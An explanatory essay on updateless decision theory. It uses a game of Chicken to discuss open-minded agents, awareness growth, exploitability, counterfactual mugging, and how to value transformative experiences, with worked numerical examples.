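Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring, is certain that the predictor will swerve, and then sees it dare. She can't apply Bayes' rule, since she gave this event a probability of zero. It now occurs to her that some predictors always dare. (She might also suspect that her eyes have deceived her, but Macé and colleagues leave that possibility aside.)

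A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. Alice drives on as if the thought had never occurred to her. Her behaviour is consistent over time, but Macé and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable when the original prior left out something important.

An *open-minded* updateless agent works out what prior it should have had at time 0, given everything it can now conceive of. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it follows the one this prior ranks best. If Alice thinks she should have divided her probability equally between the two types, $p$ is 1/2, daring was worth −5, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues call equal division unrealistic and suggest that she might instead ask what kinds of evolutionary process could have shaped the other driver, and how often each would produce a driver who always dares. Their definition doesn't determine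 which method she should use. Under either method, Alice isn't conditionalising, because she replaces her prior instead of updating it on having seen the predictor dare.

An agent could avoid the problem by thinking longer before committing, but in Chicken the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. Each driver has a reason to commit before working out what might go wrong. Macé and colleagues worry that this pressure could lead early artificial general intelligences to make catastrophic commitments, for example because they had not thought of the other side's ideas about fairness.

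If Alice's prior had covered every computable kind of predictor, she would have had a value for $p$ from the start and would not have needed to revise anything. The completeness argument therefore rules out discoveries like hers. In two variants constructed for this reference, she makes discoveries that a complete set of hypotheses wouldn't prevent. In both, she already knows about crazy predictors, and $p$ is 0.07 throughout. Daring is worth −0.7, so she commits to it.

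| Response to a daring predictor | Original game | After Alice discovers braking | After a crash comes to cost her 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Brake | Not considered | −0.5 | Not considered |
| Best policy | Dare | Brake | Swerve |

### Variant one: a brake pedal

After Alice commits, but before the predictor moves, she discovers that her car has a brake. Braking is worth −0.5 to her when the predictor dares. Suppose the normal predictor also dares if it foresees that she will brake. Both types then dare, so a policy of braking is worth −0.5, which is better than −0.7.

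Daring still beats swerving by 0.3, so Alice only has to add a figure for braking, but she can't get that figure from her old model. With two possible moves by the predictor and two responses to each, she had four policies, and the model included a normal predictor's reply to each. With three responses there are nine policies, and the model includes no reply to the five that involve braking. If a normal predictor would swerve on foreseeing that she will brake, the policy would be worth only $0.07\times(-0.5)=-0.035$. None of Alice's existing probabilities needs to change, but she needs a new belief about how the predictor replies to braking.

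If an agent discovers an action that had been available all along, "the policy I should have chosen" has a fairly clear meaning. The brake was in the car at time 0, so Alice could have used it, and the best policy is the best one the car allowed. The phrase is less clear if a garage fitted the brake later, as the owner did with the vent. No policy at time 0 could then have named the brake, although Alice could have adopted a general rule to use any device fitted later that improved her prospects.

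Policies are also harder to list than actions when awareness can grow. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), a paper on collective decisions, points out that agents who are unaware of some situations they may later face don't know all their strategies. Alice might know about the brake and still have no plan for an icy road if she has never thought of ice.

A discovery can also remove an action. Suppose Alice learns that her car steers itself out of the way of obstacles, which makes daring impossible. A closed-minded agent would then have a plan it can't carry out and no instructions for what to do instead. Macé and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because the agent could be open-minded in such cases or follow the possible policy closest to its plan. The second solution requires a measure of closeness. Braking resembles daring in that the car stays in its lane,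 but if the aim was to make the other driver give way, neither braking nor swerving comes close.

### Variant two: a new concern

In the second variant, Alice has no brake. After committing, she comes to care about the other driver, whose death she had never considered as a cost. A crash is now worth −20 to her instead of −10. The probability of a crash if she dares is still 0.07, so daring is worth −1.4, while swerving is still worth −1. The threshold for $p$ has fallen from 1/10 to 1/20.

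Alice should have committed to swerving if she judges the policies by her present utility function, but she was right to commit to daring if she judges them by the one she had at time 0. Macé and colleagues define the open-minded policy as the one that is best from a hypothetical state of knowledge at time 0. Their definition specifies which beliefs to use, but not which values. They list as an open question whether agents should be open-minded about their values, and connect it to the problem of ontological shifts.

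Alice's old and new utility functions sometimes give the same answer. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models agents that refine their values, and it treats refinement as stating more precisely the commitments an agent already endorses, rather than transforming its preferences. If Alice always held that every death matters but had never applied this to the person in the other car, then her old utility function, fully worked out, also assigns −20 to a crash, and she should have committed to swerving under either function. But if she used not to care about that person and now does, she has to choose between the two functions.

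She could combine her present values with her old beliefs. She goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, finds the policy that best serves her current utility function, and follows it. This makes her swerve. But this combination is strange, because she sets aside nearly everything she has learned while keeping values she may have acquired from the same experiences. If she goes back so far that she doesn't know who or where she is, it's hard to see how she could still know what she cares about.

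She could instead choose a policy at time 0 without knowing what her later values will be. She would have to weigh all the utility functions she might come to have against one another. There is no standard way to do this because the units of each function are arbitrary.

A third suggestion is to go back to Alice's earlier preferences as well as her earlier beliefs, including her preferences about how her values should change. The earlier Alice chooses a policy and a rule for how her later values will depend on what she later knows, picking the pair that best satisfies her earlier preferences. If she wants to adopt any concern that a better understanding of other people would give her, the rule makes a crash count as −20 and she swerves. If she wants only to protect her original goals, she dares. On this account, a commitment might require her to change her utility function, which sounds odd,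 but perhaps no odder than requiring her to act against her present interest.

The third suggestion settles whose utility function to use, but only if the earlier Alice had preferences about how her values should change. When she chooses a rule at time 0, she also can't mention a concern she hasn't yet conceived of. She can only describe the kinds of change she would accept, such as those that come from meeting people and not from hypnosis. Once she has fixed the rule, the values it produces are just more observations for her policy to respond to, so her values at time 0 still determine how the policy responds to her later ones.

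### Uncertain values in an updateless agent

*Geometric UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory, shows that whether an agent with a list of its possible values can do without such a rule, and treat a change in its values as ordinary learning, depends on what those values are about. In one example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it values puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which when it discovers which of two worlds it is in. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and filling one with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. If each value applies only in its own world, making puppies everywhere is worth 45 on average, making rainbows everywhere is worth 50, and making whichever the evidence favours is worth 95, so the updateless agent lets the evidence decide.

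Now suppose each possible value covers both worlds, so that if puppies matter at all, they matter in the rainbow world too. The essay's term for such values is "nosy neighbours". Making rainbows everywhere gives 200 with probability one half, an average of 100. Making puppies everywhere gives 90, and following the evidence gives 95. The agent therefore commits to rainbows and keeps making them even if it learns that it values puppies.

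Whether this is a mistake depends on what the equal weights stand for. As one side put it in the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, if the weights describe the agent's preferences, it should make rainbows. If they describe its uncertainty about which value is true, it would do best to pursue the true one. Alice could treat her concern for the other driver either way, but only if it was on her list at time 0, because otherwise it has no weight to interpret.

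### Who gains from Alice's discovery?

Open-mindedness gives others a reason to influence what Alice becomes aware of. In the original case, suppose she first learns about crazy predictors when she sees the predictor dare, and then decides she should have given them a probability of 0.2. Daring was worth −2, so she swerves. A normal predictor foresees this and dares because doing so will make her aware of crazy predictors. She then gets −1 from a predictor that would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an opponent does best by increasing the agent's awareness and the agent's revised policy does worse against that opponent than the old one.

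They reply that Alice's new policy is still better under her revised prior. She loses 1 against a normal predictor, but she avoids a crash with a crazy one, and she can't tell which she is facing. The same calculation applies to the other two discoveries, though Macé and colleagues don't consider them.

| Discovery | Change if the predictor is normal | Change if it is crazy | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
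| Crazy predictors, $p=0.2$ | −1 | +9 | +1 |
| Braking, $p=0.07$ | −0.5 | +9.5 | +0.2 |
| New concern, by her new utility | −1 | +19 | +0.4 |
| New concern, by her old utility | −1 | +9 | −0.3 |

In the first two rows, the average change is positive, so the reply to the exploitation objection works. A normal predictor that pointed out the brake to make Alice use it would be acting in its own interest, but at time 0 Alice would still have wanted to know about the brake. In the last two rows, the result depends on which utility function is used. A predictor that gives Alice a new value has talked her into a worse policy by her old utility function, but has saved her from a reckless commitment by her new one. The reply therefore can't be used for new values until Alice has settled which utility function to evaluate the change with.

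Alice could also adopt a compromise, which Macé and colleagues call *unexploitable* open-mindedness. She revises her policy after a discovery unless the revision would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps her old one. At $p=0.2$ she therefore keeps daring, with an expected loss of 2, although she believes she would lose only 1 by swerving. Macé and colleagues think this compromise puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

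A critic can object that open-mindedness moves the race to commit without ending it. If Alice swerves once she takes crazy predictors seriously, a normal predictor has a reason to become one by committing first, and $p$ should rise as more predictors do so. A defender can reply that a fully aware Alice would have faced the same pressure. Open-mindedness gives her the policy she would have had if she had thought of everything at the start, and in this example that policy still loses out to opponents who commit early.

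### Which prior to go back to

An updateless agent with a universal prior needs no new hypotheses, so it might seem to have no use for an open mind about its beliefs. Demski (2024) argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that it does, because a broad prior doesn't tell the agent which prior to endorse. ("UDT" stands for updateless decision theory.)

Demski starts from the standard puzzle *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for \$100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you \$10,000, provided you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $0.5\times10{,}000-0.5\times100=4{,}950$ dollars, so an updateless agent pays even after it sees tails. In Demski's version, Omega comes back every week and asks for another \$100 because of the same toss. Judged from before the toss, each payment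 is as good a bet as the first, so the agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has given up \$10,000 for the sake of a world it knows doesn't exist. Demski expects many readers to have doubts by then.

Those doubts depend on intuition, but his other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent's prior gives some weight to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse Omega, even when it can see that it isn't in Lizard World. The same thing can happen to Alice. At $p=0.07$, committing to daring gains her 0.3. If her prior gives a weight of one in a thousand to lizards who give 400 to drivers who swerve, their reward adds 0.4 to the expected value of swerving, so she swerves. An agent that updated would ignore the lizards' reward once it saw that it was on Earth.

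A universal prior includes Lizard World and many worlds like it. Their effects might cancel out, because the lizards reward daring in other worlds, but nothing guarantees this. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably fail to learn. He grants that an agent that trusts its prior has a reason to obey the lizards, but he calls this a "prior reason" and distinguishes it from a good reason.

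One remedy Demski considers is to let the agent update late. At time $t$ it acts on the prior it would have had after its first $f(t)$ observations, where $f(t)$ grows without limit. If $f(t)$ is half of $t$, the agent in week 100 plans using its prior from week 50. It can still pay Omega a few times, but it eventually updates on the coin toss and stops paying. Demski uses this proposal to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn and that applications of the theory rely on the unstated assumption that they won't. He doesn't endorse it as a rule of rationality.

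He also imagines a critic who says that any agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. He replies that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unmodified either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched results on this question. It defines a policy as a map from a given space of observations to a given space of actions, some of which modify the agent, so the formalism doesn't cover a discovery like the brake pedal.

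Demski argues that agents need to learn which prior to use. In Demski's example, people have found the correct human utility function and can build a working updateless machine, and only have to give it a prior. A very broad prior would make the machine sacrifice people's interests for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. People's own prior would be better, but nobody can write it down. If the builders had narrowed it to two candidates, and hedging equally between them would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one, they would want the machine to find out which is right and stop hedging. Demski thinks that people are in the machine's position, since they are still working out which beliefs they endorse, and that they should revise their priors as they learn.

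A predictor that always dares needs a shorter program than one that simulates Alice, so a preference for short programs could easily put $p$ above Alice's threshold of 1/10. As with the newts, the choice of universal machine can reverse the decision, for instance if one machine gives 0.07 and another gives 0.12. Both machines' priors are universal, so completeness gives her no reason to prefer either. Seeing the predictor dare doesn't correct $p$, because she has already used it to choose her response.

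### Planning for growth in awareness

So far Alice has revised her policy after each discovery. She might do better to expect discoveries when she commits to a policy. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) ask whether people can plan rationally when they know that an option will show them possibilities they can't yet describe.

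Steele and Stefánsson are responding to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that the usual principles of rational choice fail for decisions such as whether to become a parent. A childless person doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her, and on Paul's account nobody can tell her. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some experiences also change a person's deepest concerns, so she can't straightforwardly compare having the experience with avoiding it. Steele and Stefánsson agree that such experiences are out of the ordinary, and describe them as growth in awareness. For example, a new parent might discover a kind of tiredness she had never thought of, or find that her enjoyment of parenthood depends on how sociable her child is.

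They don't accept that rational choice is impossible. A prospective parent can list the possibilities she knows and add a catch-all for the rest. Her preferences may already imply something about the catch-all's value. Suppose she gives the listed possibilities a total probability of 0.9, and parenthood is better than staying childless by 2 on average if one of them is true. If she still prefers to stay childless, she must think that parenthood is worse by more than 18 if the catch-all is true. But this only reveals the value she has assigned, and Paul wants to know what reason she could have for assigning it.

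Steele and Stefánsson propose that she should defer to a version of herself who has become more aware and is otherwise unchanged. Let $v$ be her current values and $v^+$ the values she might have after such growth. For an option $f$ and an event $E$, their principle is

$$v(f(E)\mid v^+)=v^+(f(E))$$

If an agent supposes that she will come to value the outcome in a certain way, she should value it that way now under that supposition. If she is sure her awareness will grow, expects her probabilities for the events to stay the same and doesn't mind which values she ends up with, her current value for the outcome should be the average of its possible future values, weighted by their probabilities.

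Suppose Alice applies this before she commits. She thinks that greater awareness will either leave the value of a crash at −10 or lower it to −20, with equal probability, though she can't say what would lower it. She should then value a crash at −15 now. At $p=0.07$, daring has an expected value of −1.05, slightly less than swerving, so she commits to swerving. She can do this without having thought of the other driver, but she needs some basis for the two possible values.

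Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she could get one from people who have already had the experience, or from her own record in similar decisions. They mention Grant and Quiggin's work on environmental policy, which relies on a pessimistic rule that the unexpected is always bad, but they favour finer distinctions. For example, someone who has changed career several times may have found that some of the surprises were moderately good and others moderately bad.

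*Unintended Consequences* uses a simpler method. It combines the agent's estimates of the chance of a surprise, $\xi(a)$, and of what a surprise would be worth, $v^*$, to value an action $a$ at

$$(1-\xi(a))\times(\text{its expected value in the models she knows})+\xi(a)\,v^*$$

If $v^*$ is −5 and daring has a one-in-ten chance of a surprise while swerving has none, daring is worth $0.9\times(-0.7)+0.1\times(-5)=-1.13$, so Alice should swerve. The method is easy to apply, but it assigns the same value to a surprise in parenthood as to a surprise on the road. Steele and Stefánsson had already criticised an earlier proposal to value the catch-all by one's general attitude to the unknown, calling it a last resort.

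Their own principle applies only to future values that Alice can now entertain, and only if she would reach them by becoming more aware, with no other change that made her less enlightened. If she expects an experience to turn her into someone she has no reason to trust, she should ignore that future self and consider only the enlightened ones. The principle also assigns values only to the outcomes of options she already has, so she can't use it to value a brake she hasn't discovered.

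The same distinction affects whether Alice should be open-minded at all. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to commit to its present policy only if open-mindedness takes more computation, could lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't now endorse, or changes how others respond to the agent. Suppose Alice expects that an hour with a persuasive opponent will lead her to value a crash at −20. If she regards that as manipulation, she should commit now to daring, which is worth 0.3 more to her than swerving. If she regards it as coming to understand what a crash does to another person, she should value a crash at −20 already and commit to swerving.
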